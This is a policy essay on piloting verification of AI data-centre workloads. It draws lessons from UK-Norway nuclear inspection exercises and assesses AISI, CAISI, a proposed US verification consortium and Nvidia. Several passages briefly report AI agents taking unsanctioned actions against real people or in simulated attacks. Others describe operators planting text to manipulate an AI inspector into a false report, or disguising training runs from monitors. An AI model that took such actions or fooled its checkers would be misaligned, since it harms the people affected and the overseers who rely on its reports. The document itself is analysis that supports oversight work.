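Many other parts of the exercise went less well. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. Covers that the hosts had draped over tools could have hidden a shielded radioactive source. Torland had too few staff, so the inspectors at times outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts supplied the equipment for the secure area, and apart from some work on the barrier, the teams only pretended to have checked it for tampering.

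Nobody had shown that the object was a bomb, either. All four green lights were correct, but the object was a piece of cobalt. Inspectors can track an item through the whole process without knowing whether it was a genuine warhead to begin with, which the partners called the initialisation problem. The Torland team supplied some documents about the bomb's history, but documents prove little unless measurements back them up. Norway and the United Kingdom had not set out to solve this problem, and they left it open.

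In the 2010 exercise, the hosts refused to release plans of the building or discuss how the container was made, and they limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors. The inspectors took "the facility" to mean the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where everyone had to change into protective clothing. Changing used up much of each visit. *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012) records that the Norwegian inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. An AI pilot could lose days to a similar disagreement over the word "training", for instance over whether it covers a customer who makes small adjustments to a finished model.

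The inspectors had good reason to be less confident in 2010, since they had seen less. The high confidence in 2009 is more worrying, because both teams reported it despite "obvious weaknesses" noted in their own account. They could later identify several moments when the host might have cheated, although nobody had tried to. King's College London, which later ran student exercises with the partners, distinguished confidence, a judgement from evidence, from trust, a belief about the other side's motives. By 2015 the partners were warning that inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse the two. An AI pilot should therefore count how many planted violations the inspectors catch rather than ask them afterwards how confident they feel, since their answers would mostly reflect how pleasant the host was.

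### Nine years for a research tool

The partners first met early in 2007 and held their first exercise nearly two years later. The information barrier did not measure plutonium until the autumn of 2012, at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland. By then it had the harder task of determining whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. After those measurements, the engineers changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and they tested it again in 2014 on reference samples. In 2015 the partners still called the barrier a research tool that would be difficult to use in the field. They published the complete design and software in 2016.

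Plant, a sympathetic critic who had himself given talks about the barrier, calls the first three years tentative and thinks their value was mainly diplomatic. Britain and the United States got far more technical work done over the same period, with less publicity. But the British and Norwegian governments faced questions at the start about whether Norway might learn something it shouldn't, and Plant counts it as a success that such collaboration now seems unremarkable. He also reports that the Norwegians didn't accept until after the 2010 exercise that the security problems the British kept raising were genuine.

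That last point matters for AI because an outsider will often suspect a company of using secrecy as an excuse. A few days on site under the company's real rules may do more than a briefing to settle whether that suspicion is justified.

A lack of money explains some of the slowness. Plant estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on all its research into arms control verification, while its nuclear weapons programme was due to cost over £40 billion in a decade. Verification research therefore received less than 0.1 per cent as much as the weapons programme. The foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, had offered Britain as a "disarmament laboratory" in a June 2007 speech, which Persbo and Bjørningstad also recall, but Plant concludes that Britain did not become one.

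### Four countries at a former bomber base

In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. After two years of preparation they held a two-week exercise, LETTERPRESS, in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a British air base that had once stored nuclear weapons. The planners used real casings and containers from WE177, a British bomb retired in 1998. The exercise also covered an earlier stage in a warhead's life than before. According to the partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the teams followed warheads from their removal from deployment until delivery for dismantling, and tested ways to confirm that the host had declared everything on the site.

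An AI verifier needs that kind of completeness check too, since an inspector can examine every declared chip and still miss the undeclared ones.

The American nuclear weapons agency also took part, which Plant says was the first time the United States had done such research with non-nuclear states. A Swedish participant told him they had never had a more instructive two weeks. Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, judge the exercise a success for a multilateral inspection team and discuss its lessons. But Plant found no detailed public report like those from the UK-Norway Initiative. He also noticed that the four countries had promised a model verification "protocol" in 2016, but by 2018 this had become model "strategies". He suspects that Britain and the United States were more comfortable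 with the weaker word.

ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) described LETTERPRESS as one of many planned exercises. Two years later, Plant thought a repeat was unlikely because the exercise had been expensive and the British budget was small. Agreeing on what to publish may also have become harder with four governments involved, though this is a guess. The founding partners of an AI pilot should agree in writing on funding for later exercises and on what to publish before they add other partners.

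### An AI pilot with an open-weight model

If one partner is a country whose companies hold frontier models and the other has none, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can take the place of the cobalt. Any leak through the monitoring equipment would then expose information that is already public.

The partner without frontier models could host the first trial. Its engineers would run the open-weight model on a rack, declare that the rack does only inference, and protect the model as though it were secret. The frontier developer's engineers would inspect the rack and learn how little an inspector can see, while the hosts would learn how easily an honest operator can look evasive. A second trial could use the same model on the developer's premises, under the company's actual security rules. The developer's secret model would be used only in the last trial, if at all.

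An open-weight model is a much closer substitute for a frontier model than cobalt is for plutonium, because it runs on the same chips and produces the same kind of traffic. But it may well be smaller, and a test that uses it leaves out the developer's secret software for running models at scale. The Dounreay measurements are a reason to expect that a checking method developed on a substitute will need changes when it is used on a frontier model.

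The substitute also makes one part of the test too easy, because the inspectors can download the open model's weights and re-run any sample of the work, which they could not do with a secret model. The host could fix this by training the open model a little further on random data before the trial. The new weights would then be secret but worthless, and the host could measure exactly how close the red team came to reconstructing them. The host could also use more of the same training as the hidden violation.

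Joint design suits the taps and the box that compares hashes, because both can be simple. Each partner could build units from a shared specification and let the other pick some at random to dismantle. Joint design does not suit the AI chips, which contain billions of transistors and come from a few vendors.

The initialisation problem would recur in a new form. A hash can show that the rack ran the same model on Monday and Friday, but not that the model is the company's best rather than an old one chosen for the inspection. Inspectors might compare the declared model's answers with those of the company's public service. A match would link the declared model to a product the company sells, but wouldn't show whether the company keeps a better model for its own use.

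Norway's duty not to learn how nuclear weapons work has no counterpart in AI either. No treaty forbids a country from finding out how a frontier model works, and most countries would like to know. The contract would have to create that duty, and the equipment would have to be designed on the assumption that inspectors will ignore it.

### Friends pretending to be strangers

Britain and Norway are NATO allies, and both wanted the project to succeed. Norway had little to gain from stealing a warhead design and a great deal to lose. Participants acted hostile in 2010 because the planners had instructed them to, and they stopped on the third day, when everyone discussed what they had learned. The project therefore provides little evidence of how well the equipment or procedures would work against a partner that meant to cheat.

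Plant reports that Britain also held a technical exchange with a less friendly state, at the Mianyang site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's nuclear weapons laboratory. The location is almost all that either government has made public, and Plant assumes that no further meetings followed. In the Norway initiative, the partners put the design files on a website, and the contrast suggests that their openness depended a good deal on the friendship between the two countries.

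The techniques depend less on the two countries being allies. Swapping roles, using a secret of no real value and choosing equipment that each side can build for itself are more valuable between rivals than between allies, who could often take each other's word. An allied pair could work out the procedures cheaply and publish them. But Chinese engineers who received a finished British-Norwegian device would have the same reason to distrust it as Norway would have had to distrust a finished British one. They would need to join while the specification was still open to change, or at least build their own version and have it accepted on equal terms.

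## Britain's AI Security Institute as host

Britain also has a civilian body that could host a pilot, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government research organisation, opened in November 2023, that tests the most powerful AI models, usually before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly does this work. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so AISI has no domestic company to protect. The closest it has come to verification is a small trial in 2024.

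### A test on two hidden inputs

When an outsider tests a company's model, one of them usually has to take a risk. If the outsider hands over the questions, the company could train its model on them, and if the company hands over the model, its weights could leak. The non-profit OpenMined, with help from staff at AISI and the AI developer Anthropic, tried to remove this risk by using a secure enclave, the sealed-off part of a computer in which confidential computing takes place. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial, which they believe was the first practical use of the secure enclave in Nvidia's H100 chip for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

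Anthropic was to keep a model secret, and AISI was to keep a set of test questions secret. Each kept its material on its own servers, next to a fake version in the same format. A researcher from either organisation could write a test program using only the fakes, then submit it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Both organisations read and signed the code and the rules.

They also needed to know that the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, would run the signed code and nothing else. The hardware's attestation covered each layer of software, from the start-up firmware to the application. Services run by Nvidia and Microsoft checked the signatures, and each organisation could compare the attestation reports with what it expected. The model and the questions then travelled to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to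 the researcher and shut down, deleting whatever was left.

A similar procedure could support recomputation. The operator's weights and logs would go into the enclave, which would output only "match" or "mismatch".

The trial used stand-ins for both secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced AISI's questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the other 96% or so of the time agreeing on what to run. Some of them wished for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

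Half an hour is not long for a first attempt, but in a real pilot both sides would have to approve the checking program once and let it select its own samples. The network-tap example earlier needed 3,200 random checks, and approving each one separately at this speed would take two months of round-the-clock meetings.

### What the trial left out

Trask and colleagues assessed whether participants trusted the system, whether they could use it and how much bureaucracy it caused, but did not test it by attacking it. The H100's enclave was still in public beta at the time. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The trial used a single enclave, and Trask and colleagues warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

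The trial also covered only one program on one machine, so it could not have shown what Anthropic's other chips were doing. AISI did not host the trial in the sense relevant here, because OpenMined provided the software and Microsoft the enclave, while AISI supplied a dataset and a small cluster.

OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed the "central milestone", because neither organisation put a real secret into the enclave. Singapore's AI Safety Institute did so in 2026, when it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its own unreleased prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights.

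That test also had a weakness as a model for verification, because the enclave ran on Google's own cloud. Google was the company under examination and had physical access to the machine, so a rival government would probably not accept this arrangement. A public institute with its own machines could offer a better arrangement, but AISI has not yet done so.

### Milton's plan for a verification team

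In August 2026, Tom Milton urged the British government to make AISI the centre of this work in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Milton runs Amodo, the engineering firm with the H200 rack, which would benefit from nearly every step he recommends. He admits that Amodo is "talking our own book".

He would have AISI begin with steps that require no grants. AISI would review existing pilots, including Amodo's, as an outsider. If it had the capacity, its staff would also attack the AI side of the scheme by trying to disguise training as inference. Meanwhile, AISI would ask Anthropic and OpenAI which verification projects they most want, and build a research agenda from the answers. It would then offer grants to companies, non-profits and universities, perhaps with philanthropists or ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research.

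Milton mainly wants AISI to have a permanent verification team, modelled on its Red Team and Alignment Team. The team would hold joint experiments in which companies and governments try to break the latest tools, and he cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as the example to follow. He wants experiments with other governments in 2027 and wants ministers to put verification on the agenda of that year's AI summit in Geneva.

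For premises, Milton suggests Isambard, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and the data centres in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for such buildings. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, would help with security. Milton thinks early development should happen in public, but that red-teaming needs people with experience of state-level attack and defence. He estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI verification, so even a small team at AISI would noticeably enlarge the field.

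Outside review is the easiest part of the plan to defend, since AISI would have built none of the equipment. The permanent team is harder to defend. Milton would have it develop technology, fund British groups, host experiments and represent Britain in international talks, so somebody else would have to keep the test plan.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, support part of the plan. They link to Milton's call and suggest that AISI develop a research agenda with ARIA on verification, tools for tracing what AI agents do, or both. But they warn AISI against becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them. AISI already makes grants. In February 2026 it reported that its Alignment Project had £27 million and a first group of 60 projects. It could therefore run a grant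 round for verification without much difficulty, but it would still be better to leave the funding to ARIA so that AISI is free to criticise the results.

### Rehearsing on home ground

Milton also cites a British precedent, a series of mock weapons inspections that the country ran on its own sensitive sites in "1988/1990" to find out whether it could prove compliance without exposing confidential information. He does not name the sites or the treaty, but he probably means the practice inspections Britain held during the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which fit the dates and purpose. He also does not say how the inspections went, so his account is not evidence that the method worked.

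It is still sensible for a government to act as both inspector and inspected, because it can discover which rooms and records it would refuse to open before a foreign inspector asks to see them. One AISI group could run jobs on Isambard and hide a small training run among them, while another group tried to find it. This exercise would be cheap and would probably expose many mistakes. It would not show whether a foreign inspector would believe the result, since both groups would work for the same employer.

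### What the government has said since

Neither the government nor AISI seems to have replied publicly to Milton. Between August and late October 2026, AISI's blog covered rogue agents, biological models and evaluation tools, and no post had "verification" in its title. The government promised AISI another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so the institute could probably afford a small verification team.

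The closest thing to a response came on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact on AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists "independent verification of development" among his principles, which could include checks on how a company uses its chips. The official version, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is narrower: independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. AISI already does much of that by testing models and safeguards.

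Burnham's office also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards will be a better guide to the government's intentions than the speech. If they include a rule about what a data centre may run, someone will have to find out whether compliance can be checked.

### Staff, access and the intelligence agencies

AISI has about 100 employees, recruited from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They are good at attacking AI systems. They have published a technique for breaking the strongest safeguards on commercial models, and one of their teams tests the monitors that AI companies use on their own models. Disguising a training run as inference is a similar problem, so AISI could supply a strong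 red team to attempt it in a pilot.

AISI has a much thinner record on hardware. Its published work is mostly about models, the software environments that contain them and the people who use them. A pilot needs engineers who can install a network tap and take a suspicious one apart, and AISI would have to hire them or borrow them from the NCSC or a university. AISI also had a security failure in July 2026, when AI agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though it disclosed the incident itself.

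Access to unreleased models is AISI's best-known advantage, but it is fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. According to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but AISI had said no organisation outside the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

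A pilot with an open-weight model on Isambard could have continued through those 17 days, while one using a developer's secret model might have had to stop halfway. Before AISI plans a trial with a secret model, it should get agreement from both the company and the American government, preferably in writing.

The AI Security Institute's close ties to the intelligence agencies make it better at red-teaming but less acceptable as a host. According to the institute, Adam Beaumont, an earlier interim director, is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reports that Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in October 2026 under which they will share sensitive reports on AI through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Chinese engineers who brought a tap to Bristol would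 have to assume that GCHQ would study it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can be an "honest broker" because it is not a product of either AI superpower. Burnham has used the same phrase about Britain. AISI could plausibly play that role in a dispute between an American company and, say, the governments of France and Kenya, but less plausibly in one between Washington and Beijing. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and reported that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The finding may well be correct, but testing a Chinese model with an American agency will not help AISI look neutral in Beijing.

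### Independence on borrowed access

An institute that needs developers' goodwill to do its main job has a reason not to offend them. It can soften a report or drop an awkward test without outsiders finding out, because they see only what it publishes. The wider British government also has ties to these companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new government laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models. It also reports that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. On this view, AISI cannot be independent until Parliament gives it a right of access.

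AISI's defenders can point to its published findings. News Times reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. On 28 September 2026, while the American restriction was still in force, AISI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An institute afraid of losing access would have had good reason to delay that report. AISI also gets its money from the state, so it does not depend on the companies for income the way a commercial auditor might.

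This record is decent evidence that AISI will publish bad news about a model. It can't show what AISI left out, and a legal right of access would only partly fix that, since an American company might still have to obey its own government. But the lack of such a right matters less for a verification pilot than for AISI's usual work. AISI could run the early trials on a public computer with a public model, without needing anything from a developer. A trial on a company's premises has to be voluntary anyway until a law or treaty requires it. The contract should let the company refuse to start the trial, but should not let it block publication once it has seen how the trial is going.

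### Could the institutes host together?

Similar institutes exist in other countries, and a pilot run jointly with them might look less like a British project. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of these institutes in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the network's founding statement set no specific goals and only suggested what the members might do together.

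The network's members have since concentrated on how to test models. In July 2025 a joint exercise examined ways of testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Participants agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but the AI Security Institute reported that the best way to do so was still an open question. In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

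The members have therefore practised comparing methods, which would help them write a test plan, but they have had less practice at checking one another. In a joint evaluation, all the institutes work together to examine someone else's model, whereas in a verification pilot one of them would have to act as the operator and hide things from the others.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises two essays by members that would help anyone planning such a pilot. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding details that would help an attacker. Ten governments would probably disagree about which details to withhold after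 a successful attack on a network tap, so they should settle this before the red team starts.

China is not a member of the network, although it signed the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where AISI has its roots. Inviting China into the network would be awkward. CSIS listed the chance to extend American leadership as one of the network's benefits, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. A pilot hosted by the network could reassure members about American models, which would be useful to countries without models of their own, but China would have little reason to accept the result.

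A smaller group could move faster. The agreement with Canada mentions staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In November 2026, Britain and Norway said in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* that they would explore closer work between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart. The statement also covers shared computing infrastructure, so the two countries could plausibly run identical racks and take turns as host and inspector. However, it also includes joint development of military AI, which would make the partnership harder to present as neutral.

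The G20 offers Britain a better route to China, since both China and the United States are members. Britain could use its 2027 presidency to invite engineers from both countries to comment on a draft test plan. If they then agreed to come, AISI could provide the machines and the people who try to disguise the training run. NCSC staff could attack a copy of the equipment at another site and stay out of the building during the visit.

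## CAISI and the proposed US verification consortium

The most detailed American plan for verification pilots would create an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), run jointly by the AI industry and CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the Department of Commerce. The plan is part of a set of 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

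No organisation currently has the job of making sure that verification equipment is ready if a government suddenly needs it. By what Fist and colleagues call optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology. (Milton's figure of 15 counts only full-time engineers.)

The case for AIVEC depends mostly on international agreements. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce limits inside the United States today, but limiting only American companies could put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. A reliable agreement with China would currently require large-scale inspections or closing data centres, so they worry that "pacing" AI development could turn into pausing it. AIVEC would therefore fail at most of its purpose if only Americans trusted its equipment.

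### Members and machines

The proposal describes AIVEC as a partnership of government, philanthropists and the AI industry, but does not list its members. Chip designers and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) are expected to help with the research. AIVEC would decide which facts about AI workloads it wants to be able to verify, and by when. It would also make grants, run prize competitions and advise American diplomats on what could be verified under an agreement.

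Fist and colleagues say philanthropists could set up AIVEC without the government, but they expect government involvement to be crucial. Competing companies may not work together closely unless the government leads, and officials are better placed to say which claims an international agreement would need.

Much of the practical work would take place on shared testbeds, because the hardware is expensive. According to the Institute for Progress, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. AI companies and hyperscalers would donate machines, and teams from government, industry and nonprofits would get direct access to them. The teams could tamper with or break the verification components, which few commercial operators would allow on racks that serve customers.

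Power meters show why teams need this freedom. Training usually draws more power than inference, with large peaks when many chips work in step, so a simple meter on a data centre's supply might be enough to tell the two apart. Nobody knows whether this would still work if the operator made a training run draw power like inference, or interfered with the meter. A team with its own cluster can test both cases.

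Testbeds would also suit a newer idea, the AI inspector. This is a trusted AI system that reads the operator's secrets, reports only whether the operator has broken the agreement, and then wipes its memory. The operator might plant text that manipulates the inspector into giving a false report, and Fist and colleagues expect such tricks and the defenses against them to evolve constantly in response to each other.

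### The verifiable data centre

Components that work separately may not work together, or may slow a data centre down so much that no company would use them. AIVEC would therefore coordinate the construction of a pilot data centre whose workloads outsiders could verify. It would use the pilot to produce a complete reference design and show that the design can run frontier workloads at a reasonable cost. Fist and colleagues expect this to take a series of pilots.

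The proposal gives no price for the verifiable data centre. The nearest figure, from the research organisation RAND, is for a different facility, a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from foreign intelligence services. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale version $277–345 million.

Fist and colleagues also want the government to build a secure data centre of this kind, but to keep it separate from the verifiable one. Monitoring devices give attackers and disloyal staff more equipment to exploit, so the most verifiable data centre will not be the most secure. This is a reason to run open-weight or older models in the verifiable centre, at least at first.

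The proposal leaves open who would own the building and control access to it. If a hyperscaler did, it would be hosting equipment meant to check its own claims as well as those of other companies. A university or nonprofit could instead own the building and contract with a hyperscaler to run the machines.

### Could CAISI lead it?

CAISI's experience is mainly in testing models. It has had testing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and could test models in classified settings.

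According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. But Transformer also found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. That may be partly because AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which appears to have roughly 30.

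AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. A single rack-scale system would cost about a third of CAISI's annual budget, so CAISI would have to rely on hardware donated by the companies it checks. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and their institute has recommended a staff of 184.

They consider autonomy more important than size, and CAISI lost much of its autonomy in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says this happened after officials realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the director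 of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, then became acting head.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* says that CAISI staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm over its hacking abilities, and that they could not even communicate with other agencies. The June essay is by a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI strategy.

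News coverage supports a narrower claim. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. White House officials also had it remove the announcement of the May agreements. But CAISI was still testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer much the same in July. A complete stoppage earlier in the spring is possible, but the essay cites no source for it.

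CAISI's position had not improved by the end of the year. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. On 8 November AP reported that the centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

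Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Fist and colleagues had asked for CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official so that it could give expert advice across the government, but critics quoted by AP fear that the White House will alter or mute CAISI's findings.

In late 2026 CAISI could still offer AIVEC skilled people and good contacts at the AI companies, but it was in poor shape to lead a multi-year project. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants a law making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. Such a law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but for verification pilots it should also bar anyone outside the centre from blocking a report.

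### Companies that help to build the checks

AIVEC needs the companies' engineers because verification equipment has to fit the hardware the companies use. It would also be helping the companies design equipment that might later detect their cheating.

AI developers have some reason to make the verification instruments work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that pausing training of its best models in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company in that position wants reliable checks on its rivals, so OpenAI would have a motive to object if Google tried to weaken a network tap.

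Competition between the companies does not protect against weaknesses that suit every member. All the companies would save money if AIVEC concentrated on claims that are cheap to prove, and none wants to shut down a cluster for a day to wipe its memory. They could all honestly favour a claim that is easy to prove, such as the inference-only claim.

The companies' influence over which claims AIVEC tests and what counts as a failure is a bigger problem than their knowledge of the design. Under the proposal, AIVEC would choose the claims, pay the builders and coordinate the testbeds, and it might also judge the competitions. The companies could remain builders and donors if a body outside AIVEC controlled the test plan. They should also donate the hardware outright, so that none of them can take back a rack after an embarrassing result.

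With those changes, AIVEC could probably work well for agreements among American companies, which all operate under American law and could plausibly accept an American referee. Fist and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers could prove to one another that they do not train their models on dangerous virology data.

A Chinese developer would have much less reason to accept one. The Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, also controls exports of AI chips to China. The recommendations that accompany AIVEC would have CAISI advise on those controls and help stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. They are also meant to lengthen the American lead over China, which Fist and colleagues put at about eight months and think could exceed two years. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead would make it easier for American companies to be cautious,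 but Chinese officials are more likely to notice that the proposal for shared verification equipment comes with a plan to keep China behind.

### Intelligence agencies as the red team

Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies and other top-tier operators to test the verifiable data centre by attacking it. They also propose a competition in which teams win prizes for breaking mock agreements without being caught, but they admit that it would fall far short of what a leading state would attempt against a real treaty. A live test will miss some attacks, such as blackmailing an employee or altering a chip before delivery, so evaluators also have to look for weaknesses by studying the design.

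The agencies have the technical expertise to find flaws, but they might keep them secret. Suppose the National Security Agency discovers that a certain signal makes a network tap record the wrong hash. American negotiators would want the flaw fixed, because China could use it to hide a training run. But the agency might prefer to keep it secret so that the United States could hide a run of its own. If the flaw instead let someone read the traffic, the agency could use it to spy on every Chinese data centre that installed the tap.

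The agency might report the flaw anyway, but Chinese engineers couldn't confirm that it had reported everything. They would have particular reason for suspicion because Fist and colleagues also want the intelligence agencies to gather more information on Chinese AI companies and find out how foreign rivals use their computing power. Those are ordinary tasks for an intelligence service, but they make it hard for China to treat the same agencies as neutral testers.

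The organisers could partly check the agencies' reporting by planting flaws in the equipment before the agencies receive it. If an agency didn't report a planted flaw, the organisers would know it had either missed the flaw or withheld it. An agency that couldn't tell planted flaws from real ones would risk being caught whenever it withheld one. It would probably still take that risk for an exceptionally useful flaw, so the test would mostly catch carelessness.

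It would be more dependable for each state to attack its own copies of the tap, and neither side would have to share its methods. China would then rely on its own experts' failure to break the tap, much as the Soviet scientists in Nevada relied on their own seismic recorders. American intelligence agencies could still advise AIVEC, but their approval would count as evidence only for the United States.

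### Building first and inviting rivals later

In a footnote, Fist and colleagues concede that US government involvement might lower foreign governments' confidence in the technology. Ideally, they say, several governments would take part in the research or at least be able to see it. But they think the work is so urgent that setting AIVEC up quickly probably matters more than international support.

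There is a good argument for this, because rivals can't examine a prototype that doesn't exist, and talks about joint design could take years without producing one. CORRTEX was also an American invention, though the Soviet Union accepted it only after watching it in use at both test sites, and only alongside its own seismic method.

The argument therefore holds only if China can still change the equipment when it first sees it. AIVEC would have to publish the complete design of each device, including its circuit diagrams, software and manufacturing instructions. The design should use parts that Chinese engineers can buy or make without an American export licence, so that they can build the device themselves.

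AIVEC would also have to publish its test plans before testing begins, and afterwards report how many planted violations the equipment detected and how often it raised a false alarm. If a red team breaks a device, AIVEC should disclose the failure publicly, even if the details have to wait until engineers fix it. AIVEC should do all this before it settles on the reference design for the data centre, because changes will be much more expensive after that.

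CAISI could not promise any of this in late 2026, because the White House had stopped it from publishing even its assessments of AI models. So the argument for building first is currently stronger for a consortium in which a nonprofit member owns the designs and has a contractual right to publish the results. CAISI could still tell that consortium which claims the government cares about and help bring the companies together. The nonprofit would need to keep its work unclassified, or the government could block publication anyway.

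Fist and colleagues want the network of national AI institutes to work on verification techniques with countries outside it, including China. They also want the United States to use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to discuss which technologies the two countries would use, and whether they would check each other or rely on a third party.

Other countries would also have to be involved, because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power abroad. The White House says, for instance, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. An agreement that covered such a model would need equipment that Thailand would allow in its data centres, so Thai engineers should see the draft design too.

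## Chip vendors: Nvidia and the dispute over trusted hardware

The chips in Thailand and in Amodo's rack came from Nvidia. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, so almost any pilot outside China will have to use its hardware. The company could also host a pilot, since it has the machines and its engineers understand them best. But it would have more to lose from an embarrassing result than most other hosts.

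### What outsiders cannot look up

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to determine how confidential computing works on Nvidia's H100 chip. The team, from IBM and Ohio State University, still had to do a lot of detective work. Nvidia's public overviews show the chip's security processors in diagrams but barely explain what they do. Its patents are more detailed but worded broadly enough to cover many different designs. Most of the relevant software is closed, so the team intercepted messages between the driver and the chip and inferred the rest. They found conflicting accounts of which processor handles attestation in Nvidia's patents and in a talk at its own conference. They could not tell for certain which was right, but concluded that the answer made no difference to security.

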